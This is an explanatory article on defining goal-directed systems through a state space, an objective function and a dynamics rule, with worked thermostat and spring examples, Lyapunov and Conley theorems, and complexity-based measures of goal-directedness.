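# Defining goal-directed systems by a state space, an objective function and a dynamics rule

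## What are the state space, the objective function and the dynamics rule?

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends towards a particular outcome. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have discussed goal-directedness as part of teleology, the study of ends and purposes. Biologists rely on the concept when they describe a thirsty antelope heading for a river, and engineers rely on it when they build a homing missile.

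Goal-directedness is hard to define. An animal looking for food and a stone falling off a cliff obey the same physical laws, and an observer could have predicted where each would end up. Yet almost everyone would say that the animal has a goal and the stone does not.

On one very general definition, a system is goal-directed if its state tends to move towards higher values of some function on its possible states. Making this exact requires a state space, which is the set of possible states; an objective function, which scores them; and a dynamics rule, which specifies how each state leads to the next. This definition identifies goal-directed systems by how they behave now, as most later writers have tried to do. On an older view, the goal, a state still in the future, draws the animal towards it. Heylighen and Joslyn remark in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* (2001) that this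 looks unscientific, if not mystical, to a Newtonian, because a state that does not yet exist would be influencing the present.

### Purpose as error correction

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the approach to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Generalizing from this work in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed to study any object, living or not, purely through its inputs and outputs.

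Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour passive when all its energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws an object, and active when the object supplies the energy. Active behaviour counted as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal was a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, so they did not count its running as purposeful, whatever its maker intended. They did count a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as having a purpose of its own.

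The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the error, or gap between its present position and the target, controls what it does next. A snake striking at a frog can't correct its strike this way, because the strike is over before signals about the frog's movements could pass through the snake's nerves and change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is continuously controlled by its own error. This definition doesn't require a cause in the future, because the error exists in the present and a deterministic machine can respond to it. They also saw how feedback can fail. A machine that steers by a moving light and overshoots receives a stronger correction the other way, overshoots again, and may swing wider each time until it misses altogether. They pointed out that patients with disease of the cerebellum spill a glass of water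 on its way to the mouth in much the same way.

In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby says that one aim of the programme that followed was to find what such machines and organisms have in common, so that a system could be said to have goals independently of human purposes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still uses the 1943 idea, presenting it as the discovery that goal-directedness is structural and consists in sensing a gap between the current state and the target state and acting to reduce it.

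Each state of the system has an error, which is a number. The negative of that number is a score that is highest at the goal. The general definition keeps this score but drops the requirement that something in the system measure it, which makes the definition much broader.

### The triple

The *state space*, X, is the set of all conditions a system can be in, as distinguished by whoever describes it. For a simple pendulum, the example in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), the angle and angular velocity are enough to specify the state. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right. State spaces can also be enormous. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Cool, Hartl and colleagues study simulated creatures that live on a grid of cells, each holding a value between 0 and 1. Their state space is the set of all possible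 ways to fill the grid.

The *objective function*, U: X → ℝ, gives each state a real number, with higher numbers for states nearer the goal. Many authors call it a utility function. In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024), a rational agent chooses actions to maximise this function, or its expected value when the outcome is uncertain. The definition used here doesn't require the system to contain U, compute it or choose anything, since U may be just a way for someone describing the system to score its states.

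A function on states can also express simpler notions of a goal. Heylighen and Joslyn start with a single preferred state, such as the setting of a thermostat. They widen this to a set of acceptable states, such as human body temperatures between about 35 and 40 degrees, and then to a "fitness" function that ranks every state against every other. A single preferred state corresponds to U = −(distance from that state). A *target set*, the set of states that count as reaching the goal, corresponds to a U that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. A function can also express goals that have no end point. For example, a vehicle meant to go as fast as possible, with no top speed, has no target set, but its speed can serve as U.

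The *dynamics rule* takes the present state to the next one. It comes in three common forms.

- A map f: X → X, for time that moves in steps. If x is the present state, the next state is x′ = f(x).
- A differential equation dx/dt = F(x), for continuous time. F gives the direction and speed of change at each state.
- A Markov chain, for systems with chance in them. P(x, y) is the probability that the next state is y when the present one is x, and for each x these probabilities add up to 1.

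The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), built the subject up from maps. He defined a transformation as a table showing what each state changes into, without explaining why. He called it closed if it never leads outside the original set of states, and single-valued if each state has only one successor. A map from X to X is both, but a Markov chain doesn't have to be single-valued. Ashby thought that starting with discrete steps lost nothing, because one can make the steps smaller and smaller until the limiting, continuous case becomes clear.

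In all these forms, the next state, or its probability, depends only on the present state. If the past matters, X must include a record of it. The rule also covers anything in the surroundings that acts on the system, so the rule for a room includes the weather.

Applying f repeatedly to a state x gives the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, which is called the *trajectory* from x. The state after n steps is fⁿ(x). A *perturbation* is an outside disturbance that moves the system to a different state, from which it continues to follow f.

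### What "tends to increase" can mean

The loose word in the definition is "tends", and it has at least three readings that disagree about quite ordinary systems.

On the *stepwise reading*, the objective never falls from one moment to the next. For a map this means

U(f(x)) ≥ U(x) for every x in X.

In continuous time, the condition is dU/dt ≥ 0 along every trajectory. For a Markov chain, the condition is U(y) ≥ U(x) whenever P(x, y) > 0, so no possible transition lowers U.

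The *average reading* allows bad luck and requires only that the objective's expected value never falls:

E[U(x′) | x] = Σ P(x, y) U(y) ≥ U(x) for every x in X, summing over all y.

Suppose an animal follows a faint scent to food by trial and error. Each step takes it one metre nearer the food with probability 0.6 and one metre further away with probability 0.4, and it stays put once it arrives. Let U be minus its distance from the food in metres. Until the animal arrives, U falls with probability 0.4 at each step, so the animal does not satisfy the stepwise reading. But the expected change in U is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 per step, so it satisfies the average reading.

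The *recovery reading* ignores individual steps and looks at where the system ends up, from many starts and after perturbations. For a map, there must be a high level c and a wide set of starting states B such that, for every x in B,

U(fⁿ(x)) ≥ c for all n beyond some N, where N may depend on x.

If the dynamics rule is random, this must hold with probability 1 or close to it. The definition needs no separate clause for perturbations, because a perturbation that leaves the system in B only gives it a new starting state. "High" and "wide" remain matters of degree. B must be much larger than the set of states that score at least c, or the condition would be nearly trivial.

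Any system that passes the stepwise reading also passes the average reading, and the two are equivalent when the rule involves no chance. The recovery reading is independent of both. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it follows the rule f(x) = x, which Ashby calls the identical transformation. No objective ever falls under this rule, so the rock passes the stepwise reading for every U, but it never returns after a push. A common household device can fail in the opposite direction, passing the recovery reading but not the stepwise one.

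The stepwise reading uses only the order in which U ranks the states, so rescaling U without changing that order doesn't change the verdict. The average reading depends on the sizes of the numbers, so the same rescaling can change its verdict. If the scent-following animal's score is minus the square of its distance from the food, the ranking of positions stays the same, but the animal now fails the average reading within two metres of the food. At one metre its score is −1, and its expected score after the next step is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6. This dependence on scale is awkward in a definition of goals, unless there is some reason to prefer one scale over another.

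### Attractors and basins

Dynamical systems theory already had terms for the pattern in the recovery reading. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that trajectories approach and then stay in. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system reaches it. The mathematician John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define "reaches" precisely. A state x belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, however small, the trajectory from x is inside that neighbourhood from some step onwards. Under this definition, the trajectory may keep getting closer to A without ever arriving.

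A state shouldn't count as an attractor just because a system can rest there. A pencil balanced exactly on its point stays there, but the slightest breath of air knocks it over. Milnor, in *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985), excludes such cases by requiring that the starting states drawn to the attractor have more than zero volume, so that a randomly chosen start has some chance of being among them. He also requires that no smaller closed set within the attractor attract the same starts, apart from a set of zero volume. Without this second condition, an attractor could include irrelevant states.

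In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) uses these terms to define a goal as an attractor. The system compensates for any perturbation that leaves it inside the attractor's basin, so it can reach the same end from different starting points, a property called equifinality. Heylighen adds that the attractor must be "far-from-equilibrium", to exclude systems that merely settle to rest.

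The end can be a family of states rather than a single one. Cool and colleagues' creatures keep their shape while drifting across the grid, so each one's attractor includes the same form at every position and heading. A creature may regain its form after a disturbance but travel in a new direction. If the disturbance pushes it out of the basin of attraction, it dies or turns into something else. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) is stricter and requires a system that enters its goal to remain there forever.

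### A heated room

Suppose it is 10 degrees outside. At each time step a room loses 20% of the gap between its own temperature and the outside, and a heater adds 4 degrees if the room is below 20. The state space is the set of possible room temperatures T. The dynamics rule is

T′ = T − 0.2(T − 10) + 4 if T is below 20,
T′ = T − 0.2(T − 10) if T is 20 or more.

The natural objective is U = −(T − 20)², which is 0 at 20 degrees and negative everywhere else. Starting at 16 degrees, the room loses 1.2 degrees and gains 4, reaching 18.8. It then loses 1.76 and gains 4, reaching 21.04. The heater is now off, and the room cools to 18.83. The table compares this room with an identical one whose heater is disconnected. The unheated room also has an objective, V = −(T − 10)², which is highest at the outside temperature.

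| Step | T, heater working | U = −(T − 20)² | T, heater off | V = −(T − 10)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −16 | 16 | −36 |
| 1 | 18.8 | −1.44 | 14.8 | −23.04 |
| 2 | 21.04 | −1.08 | 13.84 | −14.75 |
| 3 | 18.83 | −1.36 | 13.07 | −9.44 |
| 4 | 21.07 | −1.14 | 12.46 | −6.04 |

U climbs steeply, then falls between steps 2 and 3, so the thermostat fails the stepwise reading. Because the rule involves no chance, it fails the average reading as well. U keeps falling at every second step, by smaller and smaller amounts, as the room's temperature approaches a permanent alternation between about 18.89 and 21.11 degrees. U falls most when the room starts at the goal. At exactly 20 degrees the heater is off, the room cools to 18, and U drops from 0 to −4. Under the 2014 condition that a system must stay in its goal once there, 20 degrees could not be this thermostat's goal.

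The recovery reading gives the opposite result. The alternating pair of temperatures is an attractor, and its basin is the entire range of temperatures in the model. With c = −4, the target set is every temperature from 18 to 22 degrees. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 12, it goes to 15.6, then 18.48, then 20.78. If a crowd of guests warms it to 26, it goes to 22.8, then 20.24, then 18.19. In both cases, the temperature stays in the target set once it gets there. This is what people mean when they say that a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees.

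One could attribute the falls in U to the heater, which is either fully on or fully off. If it instead added 2 degrees per step when the room was at 20, plus 0.3 degrees for each degree of shortfall, the room would halve its distance from 20 at every step and U would never fall. One could also attribute the falls to the objective, since a cruder one, worth 1 between 18 and 22 degrees and 0 outside that range, never falls even with the original heater. There is a definite mathematical answer to how far such changes can go and which systems have some objective that they never lower. Neither change affects the other half of the table.

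With the heater off, the gap between the room and the outside shrinks by a fifth at every step, whatever the room's starting temperature. V therefore rises at every step until the gap is gone, so the unheated room passes the stepwise reading and hence the average reading. It also passes the recovery reading, because it returns towards 10 degrees after being warmed or chilled. Its temperature follows a moving target, the weather, just as the temperature of a thermostatically controlled bath follows its setting. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) includes a tracing of such a bath, in which the temperature followed each change to the setting, "the set temperature being treated as if it were a goal". Ashby accepted the comparison, at least as a manner of speaking. He wrote that a pendulum pushed to either side develops a force towards the middle, and that a medieval scientist would have said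 "the pendulum seeks the centre".

*Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992) opens with a pendulum returning to rest as a clear example of a system without a goal. There is no more reason to attribute a goal to a room cooling down on a cold day. Yet the cooling room meets the strictest reading of the definition at every step and from every starting state, while a thermostat, which engineers built to bring a room to a set temperature, fails it every other step.

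## Which systems raise some objective function?

The cooling room passes the stepwise reading because someone chose its objective, V, to suit it. The bare definition doesn't restrict that choice. An objective that gives every state the same number never decreases, whatever the dynamics rule, so every system passes trivially. A more informative test is whether a system has an objective that actually rises, and nearly all systems do.

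### Scoring a state by its future

Let the state space be the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and let the rule be to square the number and keep the last two digits. Starting from 2, the trajectory is 2, 4, 16, 56, 36, 96, after which it returns to 16 and repeats the last four numbers forever. Starting from 7, it goes to 49, then to 1, and stays there. This procedure has no apparent goal, but it still raises an objective function, and the method for finding one works for every deterministic system with finitely many states.

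If X has n states, a trajectory must repeat a state within n steps. Each state has only one successor, so after the repeat the trajectory does what it did before, and goes round the same cycle for ever. Let s(x) be the number of steps from x to the first state on a cycle, and let

U(x) = −s(x).

If x is not on a cycle, then f(x) is one step closer to a cycle, so s(f(x)) = s(x) − 1 and U(f(x)) = U(x) + 1. On a cycle, U stays at 0. U therefore never falls, and it rises by exactly one at each step until the trajectory enters its cycle. For the squaring rule, U(2) = −2, U(4) = −1 and U(16) = 0.

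No objective function can rise at every step of a cycle. Suppose U did so on the cycle x₀ → x₁ → … → x₀. Then U(x₀) < U(x₁) < … < U(x₀), so U(x₀) would be less than itself. Any rise on a cycle requires a fall elsewhere on it, so an objective that the system never lowers must have the same value at every state on the cycle. This applies to any system that has cycles, including some populations under natural selection.

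The thermostat-controlled room ends up in a two-state cycle, alternating between about 18.89 and 21.11 degrees. The room failed the stepwise reading with U = −(T − 20)², but it passes with W, defined as minus the distance from T to the nearer of those two temperatures. When the room is below 20, its gap from 18.89 becomes a gap from 21.11 that is four-fifths as large, and at 20 or above the reverse happens. So W rises at every step until the room is in its cycle. As the room goes from 16 to 18.8, 21.04 and 18.83 degrees, W goes from −2.89 to −0.09, −0.07 and −0.06. But W is an odd description of a thermostat set to 20 degrees, because it is lower at 20 than at any other temperature between 18.89 and 21.11.

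### Climbing in continuous time

In continuous time, the simplest systems that raise an objective are those that climb it by the steepest route. The gradient ∇U is the vector of U's rates of change along each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which U rises fastest. If the rule is dx/dt = ∇U, the chain rule gives

dU/dt = ∇U · dx/dt = ∇U · ∇U = |∇U|².

A square is never negative, so U rises unless the gradient is zero, in which case the system is at rest. Mathematicians call these gradient systems, though they usually write them as going down V = −U.

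Any equation dx/dt = F(x) for one variable on a line is a gradient system, because U can be the integral of F. For a room that cools continuously at r times the difference between its temperature T and the outside temperature of 10, U is −(r/2)(T − 10)², the same objective as before apart from scale.

With more variables, an objective can have several peaks. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* includes an example system that descends V = x₁²(x₁ − 1)² + x₂². Its objective, −V, has peaks of equal height at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The system climbs the first if x₁ starts below ½ and the second if it starts above ½. If x₁ starts at exactly ½, the system climbs to the pass between the peaks, where the objective is −1/16, and stays there. An objective can therefore rise throughout a trajectory without approaching its highest value.

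Most systems with two or more variables are not gradient systems in this plain sense. Take a weight on a spring with friction, where x is its displacement and v its velocity:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −2x − 2v.

If the right-hand sides were the components of a gradient, the first would change with v at the same rate as the second changes with x. These rates are 1 and −2, so the weight does not follow the steepest ascent of any function as it spirals in towards rest.

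It does raise something, though. A *Lyapunov function* is a function that never rises along any trajectory, so its negative is an objective that the system never lowers. The obvious candidate here is the energy, x² + v²/2, which changes at the rate −2v². The energy falls while the weight is moving but is momentarily steady at the end of each swing, when v = 0. A strict Lyapunov function must fall everywhere except at rest points. Doubling the energy and adding xv produces one:

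L = 2x² + v² + xv, dL/dt = −(x² + 2v² + (x + v)²).

The objective −L rises at every moment until the weight is at rest.

Finding L took some ingenuity, but a general theorem guarantees that such functions exist. A rest point is asymptotically stable if the system stays near it after a small push and eventually returns to it. *Strict Lyapunov functions and energy decay in Hamiltonian chains with degenerate damping* (2024) restates the theorem that every such point has a strict Lyapunov function. So whenever a system returns to such a point after a small push, some objective function rises.

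### Any way up can be the steepest

In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved that if an equation has a strict Lyapunov function, then away from its rest points it is a gradient system in some geometry. Requiring a goal-directed system to follow a gradient would therefore tighten the definition very little.

The geometry matters because the steepest route is the one that gains the most height for the distance covered, which depends on how one measures distance. Someone walking up a hillside at a slant is not taking the steepest route. But a mapmaker could stretch the map in some directions and squeeze it in others until the path crosses the contour lines at right angles, which would make it the steepest route on the new map.

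The proof does this at every state where the system is moving. A strict Lyapunov function falls there, so the motion crosses its level sets, the sets of states with equal values. Any small displacement therefore splits into a part along the motion and a part within the level set. The proof defines these two parts as perpendicular and sets the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which the function falls. With distances measured this way, the system follows the steepest route down the Lyapunov function, and hence up its negative. Lengths within the level sets can be chosen freely, so many geometries work.

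Rest points can be an obstacle. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) gives the example of dx/dt = −x with x⁴ as the Lyapunov function. The geometry then has to multiply squared lengths by 4x², so lengths vanish at the rest point, x = 0. Using x² instead solves the problem, because the factor is then 2 everywhere. No such change helps for the weight on the spring. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that where trajectories spiral around a rest point in this way, no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function has a suitable geometry that includes the point.

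That exception applies at only one point. Everywhere else, the spiralling weight follows a gradient just as much as a system that heads straight for its peak. Requiring a system to follow a gradient therefore excludes very few systems unless someone also fixes the geometry in advance.

### Conley's theorem

A Lyapunov function for one rest point covers only the states near it, or at most its basin. Charles Conley proved what is often called the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems, which covers the whole state space. It applies to continuous flows on a compact space. A continuous flow is a continuous-time rule that can be run forwards or backwards, and in Euclidean space "compact" means bounded and including the boundary. Every such flow has a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set, as Razvan summarises the theorem in *On Conley's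 Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*.

Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, defines the chain recurrent set for maps. Suppose a state follows the rule f, but after each step someone may shift it by less than ε. The state is *chain recurrent* if, for every ε > 0, some sequence of these steps leads back to it. Rest points and points on cycles are chain recurrent because they return to themselves without any shifts.

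Some states that the system never returns to are also chain recurrent. For example, a clock hand with speed 1 − cos θ, where θ is its clockwise angle from twelve, stands still at twelve and moves clockwise everywhere else. It slows so much as it approaches twelve that it never arrives, so no trajectory goes all the way round. But a tiny push past twelve sends the hand round again, so every position is chain recurrent. A continuous objective can't rise all the way from just after twelve to just before it, because its values at those two positions must be nearly equal.

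Franks proves the theorem for reversible maps by building a function for each attractor and then combining them. Each attractor A has a matching repeller A*, the set of states outside A's basin. Franks first scores each state by its distance from A, divided by the sum of its distances from A and A*. This gives 0 on A and 1 on A*. The score may rise along a trajectory, since a trajectory can move away from A before approaching it. Franks therefore replaces each state's score with the highest score anywhere on the trajectory from that state onwards. This new score never rises, because the future of f(x) is part of the future of x. A weighted average of it over all future steps falls strictly at every state outside A and A*. There are at most countably many attractors, so Franks can add up their functions with shrinking weights to get a single function for the whole space.

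This resembles the recipe for finite systems in that a state's score comes from its future. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (2007) extends the theorem to random dynamical systems. In *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022) showed that a describer can also choose how fast the function falls, and so how fast the objective rises, on any compact set of states outside the chain recurrent set.

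### Systems that keep coming back

A frictionless pendulum keeps returning to the same angles and velocities forever, so no objective can keep rising as it swings. The pendulum's energy stays constant, so minus the energy is an objective that never falls or rises.

Mechanical systems without friction all have a property that prevents them from settling. In suitable units, the pendulum's rule is

dθ/dt = v, dv/dt = −sin θ.

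As the states in a small patch on a graph of angle against velocity move, the patch changes shape but keeps the same area. The area's proportional growth rate is the derivative of dθ/dt with respect to θ plus the derivative of dv/dt with respect to v, and both are zero. Friction adds a term −cv to dv/dt, which makes the sum −c, so the patch shrinks. Frictionless systems with many parts conserve volume in the space of all positions and momenta.

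Volume conservation rules out the recovery reading, which requires trajectories from a wide set of starts B to enter a much smaller target set and stay there. If they did, some part of B with more volume than the target set would eventually move entirely inside it. This is impossible because the dynamics preserve that part's volume as it moves.

If the whole state space also has finite volume, Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies, and almost every trajectory repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its start. This is because the starting states in any small region that never return to it have zero total volume. As they move, they occupy a new set of states at every step, which never overlaps the earlier sets and has the same volume. Infinitely many such sets fit into a finite space only if that volume is zero.

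A continuous objective that never falls must therefore be constant along almost every trajectory, because once it had risen, the system could not return to states with nearly the old value. Franks adds that if such a space is connected, arbitrarily small shifts can lead from any state to any other, so Conley's function is constant everywhere.

Yet real systems, which obey the same laws of mechanics, do appear to settle. This is partly because they can take an extremely long time to return to near an earlier state. *Defining optimization*, a page on the theory of agents, similarly suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of a trajectory in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread through the whole state space. The choice of state space also matters. A system containing a pendulum slowed by air loses energy only if its state leaves out the air molecules.

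Randomness can also keep a system from raising any objective. Suppose someone swaps two randomly chosen cards in a deck at random moments, so that any order can eventually lead to any other, and suppose some objective on these orders satisfies the average reading. Starting from an order with the highest score, the expected score after a swap can't fall, so every order that could come next must also have the highest score. The same is true of the orders that could follow those, and eventually of every order, so the objective must be constant.

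The deck does become more thoroughly mixed, however. To capture this, the describer has to make the state a probability distribution μ over orders, rather than one particular order. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, discuss a function of this kind, the relative entropy

Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/π(x)),

where π is the distribution that the process leaves unchanged. For the deck, π makes all orders equally likely. Relative entropy falls over time for every continuous-time Markov chain on a finite set that can get from any state to any other.

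Brooks and Maas report that the distribution follows the objective function's gradient, in some geometry covering all distributions with no zero probabilities, only if the chain is reversible. In the long run, a reversible chain makes each transition as often as the opposite one. The card-swapping process is reversible, but a counter that moves around three positions, mostly clockwise, is not. This test is stricter than Bárta, Chill and Fašangová's because the geometry has to include the rest point π.

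### Raising an objective and maximising one

An animal that gets nearer to food at every step may still be taking a wasteful route, so improving an objective is different from optimising it. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied a precise form of this distinction in 1964. Engineers usually start with a cost function and look for the control law that minimises it. Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding all the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal.

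A system with one variable is enough to show the difference. Let

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx.

Without control, x grows. The control u pushes x towards zero with a strength set by the gain k. The resulting dynamics are dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the objective −x² rises at the rate 2(k − 1)x². If k > 1, the objective rises whenever x is not zero. For example, at k = 1.5 it rises at the rate x².

Now suppose that both error and effort are costly, and the total cost is

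J = ∫ (qx² + u²) dt, over all future time, with q > 0.

Only the relative weight of the two terms matters, so the weight on u² can be 1. If x starts at 1, the integral of x² is 1/(2(k − 1)) and the integral of u² is k²/(2(k − 1)).

| Gain k | Rate at which −x² rises | Total error, ∫ x² dt | Total effort, ∫ u² dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | x² | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2x² | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4x² | 0.25 | 2.25 |
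| 4 | 6x² | 0.17 | 2.67 |

A gain of 1.5 produces more error than a gain of 2 and also takes more effort, because a weak push lets x linger and so has to continue for longer. No choice of q can make it optimal. The best gain for a given q is k = 1 + √(1 + q), which is always above 2. When q = k² − 2k, the cost of any control that brings x to zero is

J = kx₀² + ∫ (u + kx)² dt,

where x₀ is the starting value. The integral is smallest when u = −kx, so no other control does better, linear or not. A gain of exactly 2 is the limiting case q = 0, in which error costs nothing but the control must still bring x to zero.

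Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs, using a quantity called the return difference. If the feedback loop is cut at one point and a signal of some frequency is sent in, the return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, divided by the signal sent in. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. In the example, its squared size at frequency ω is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1), which is at least one exactly when k is at least 2. At k = 1.5, its size is only 0.5 for a constant signal.

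This result depends on limiting which costs count. If any cost is allowed, the law u = −1.5x is also optimal, because it minimises ∫ (u + 1.5x)² dt. *Defining optimization* mentions the general version of this trick, in which any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. Whether such contrived objectives should count is a separate dispute, but if they did, Kalman's theorem would not determine which laws are optimal.

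### Some function or a given function

Someone describing a given system can nearly always find an objective that it raises, but few systems raise a particular objective chosen in advance.

A deterministic rule on ten states assigns each state a successor, so there are 10¹⁰ such rules. Suppose the states have been ranked in advance, with no ties. A rule that never moves to a lower-ranked state must leave the top state where it is. It can keep the second state in place or move it to the top, which makes two options, and so on down to the bottom state, which has ten. Therefore 10! = 3,628,800 rules never move to a lower-ranked state, or about one in 2,756.

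All rules raise some objective without ever lowering it, except those that put every state on a cycle. There are also 10! of these exceptions. A rule picked at random therefore has a 2,755 in 2,756 chance of raising some objective without ever lowering it, but only a one in 2,756 chance of never lowering the objective named beforehand. With a hundred states, the latter chance is about one in 10⁴². Real systems are not random draws from all possible rules, so these figures don't show whether optimisers are rare in practice.

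*Optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up "a given state ordering". The ordering comes first, so the squaring rule doesn't qualify merely because someone can work out each number's future and score the number accordingly. But no system can be classified until someone has supplied the ordering.

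## Is a system's objective a fact about it or a choice of description?

If someone has to supply an ordering of states to classify a system, the goal may belong to that person rather than to the system. The worry is greatest when they choose the ordering after watching the system, because they can always find an objective that fits what it did. The resulting triviality objection is that if every system pursues some objective, learning that a particular system pursues one tells us nothing about it.

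Any system's behaviour maximises some objective function. Every behaviour maximises a constant function, for example, while only the system's actual behaviour maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else.

The second function seems to fail on cycles, as a commenter complained under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online essay about when purposes describe agents well. The commenter's agent always goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and no objective on states can increase at every step. The essay's author replied that a utility function can score whole histories. In the terms used here, this adds a record of the past to the state. Because the record keeps growing, the system never returns to an earlier state, and the objective can be the number of recorded moves that obeyed the system's rule, which increases by one at every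 step. Even a frictionless pendulum increases an objective of this kind. The commenter was not persuaded, because a function fitted only to past observations does not predict the agent's next move.

### Many objectives for one room

Even when an objective is sensible, others can fit the system equally well. The thermostat-controlled room passed the recovery reading with U = −(T − 20)² and the threshold c = −4. It also passes with −|T − 20| and a threshold of −2, or with −(T − 20)⁴ and a threshold of −16. All three pick out the range from 18 to 22 degrees. In general, replacing U with g(U) and c with g(c), where g is any strictly increasing function, changes neither the recovery verdict nor the stepwise one.

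The room also passes with objectives that peak at different temperatures, which are harder to dismiss as the same goal in different units. It ends up alternating between about 18.89 and 21.11 degrees, and both temperatures score above −4 on −(T − 19.5)² and on −(T − 20.5)², so the recovery reading gives no reason to prefer a peak at 20.

The settled behaviour doesn't even determine the thermostat's setting. With the same heater and weather, a thermostat set to 19.5 would end up in the same alternation, because one of the two temperatures is below 19.5 and the other is above it. To tell the two thermostats apart, someone would have to bring the room to, say, 19.7 degrees and see whether the heater came on. More observation can therefore narrow the choice of objective, but ruling out the constant function and the function that rewards whatever happens takes some further principle.

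### Charging for complexity

The obvious objection to the two trivial functions is that they save no effort. Someone who uses the constant function still has to describe everything the system does, and someone who uses the other has to write that whole description into the objective.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns this complaint into a measure. An agent's behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that takes its history and produces its next action. Its utility complexity is the length of a program that scores histories so that the agent's behaviour is optimal, plus the average number of extra bits needed to distinguish that behaviour from other equally optimal behaviours. The agent's "telos" is, up to a constant, its behaviour complexity minus its utility complexity, using the objective that makes the utility complexity smallest.

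Imagine a rat in a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits. A table of the rat's choices takes 2 bits per junction, or 2,000 bits. Suppose the rat always takes a shortest route to the food at junction 617. Naming that junction takes about 10 bits. If two exits are equally good at 200 of the junctions, recording which one the rat prefers takes one more bit at each.

| Objective | Bits to state it | Bits to pick out the rat's behaviour | Total |
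|---|---|---|---|
| Reach junction 617 quickly | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Constant | about 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Do exactly what the rat does | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The food objective saves 1,790 bits over the table, while neither trivial objective saves any. The essay's own example of high telos is an imagined AI that maximises paperclip production, which has very complicated behaviour and a very short goal. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal is to give the right answers, and stating that goal takes as long as stating what it does. The essay puts humans in between.

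But the table isn't the shortest description of the rat. A program could contain a general route-finder, the number 617 and the 200 tie-breaks. If the route-finder takes 500 bits, the rat's behaviour complexity is 710 and the saving falls to 500, which is just the length of the route-finder. A bigger maze or a cleverer-looking rat wouldn't change the saving, because any behaviour that a program can compute from a goal has a description only slightly longer than the goal.

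There are two ways round this. One is to count computing time and memory as well as length, so that a short program that searches through every possibility no longer counts as simple. The other, which *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* takes, is to make the agent uncertain about its environment. The essay measures optimality against a mixture of all the environments that a program could generate, giving more weight to those generated by shorter programs. No program can calculate that mixture exactly, so there is no general planner to use.

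A more demanding definition compares the goal with every policy that would serve it equally well. (A policy is a rule giving an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.) Write C for complexity, including any charges for time and memory. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some objective U and some beliefs about the environment, with cost D, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

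C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g.

Under the constant objective, the simplest policy does as well as any other, so g is at most trivially above zero. If the objective rewards only what the system does, the system's own policy is about as complex as the objective, and g is again about zero. A high g means that no simple policy could do equally well. The policy doesn't have to be perfect for g to be high, which matters because an animal that sometimes takes a wrong turn is not exactly optimal for any simple goal.

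But the definition is too strict for simple machines. "Heat when below 20" is about as short as "keep the room near 20", so a thermostat scores roughly zero, and a simple homing device might not score much higher. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters them by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a paperclip maximiser but can change whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed. The penalty rules out contrived objectives for complicated systems, but it doesn't settle the simple cases that people disagree about.

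### Which description predicts better?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged descriptions of a system's goals entirely by their usefulness. To take the *intentional stance* towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction (the physical stance), or from how someone designed it to work (the design stance). *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of one of Dennett's chapters, recommends that people stop arguing about whether the systems they build will "be agents".

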